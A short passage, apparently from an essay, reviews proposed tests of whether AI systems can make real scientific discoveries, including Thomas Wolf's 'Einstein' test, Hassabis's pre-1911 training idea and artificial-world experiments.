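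A few people have said, at least in part, what evidence they would accept. In 2025, Thomas Wolf, a critic and co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, proposed a test in *The Einstein AI model*: take a recent discovery that a model can't know about and see whether it starts to ask the right questions. An elegant new proof wouldn't impress him, and neither would move 37, a famously surprising move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo, but inventing a game as good as Go would. This is more than most critics offer, but he gives no pass mark and calls the design of such a test an open question.

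Hassabis's proposal to train a model on texts up to 1911 has a clear pass mark, but it doesn't specify how large a model must fail before the failure counts as evidence. *The Einstein Test* (2025) treats a pass as a strong signal of superintelligence, which supports Musk's objection that the bar is too high. Shalyt and colleagues propose both historical tests and artificial worlds. If AI systems found simple theories in the artificial worlds but none in real physics, they suggest, the remaining physical theories might be too complex or too hard to test, and AI might not be the only bottleneck. ARIA isn't sure that the criticism that models can't invent new categories is right, and has publicly asked for experiments that could settle it.
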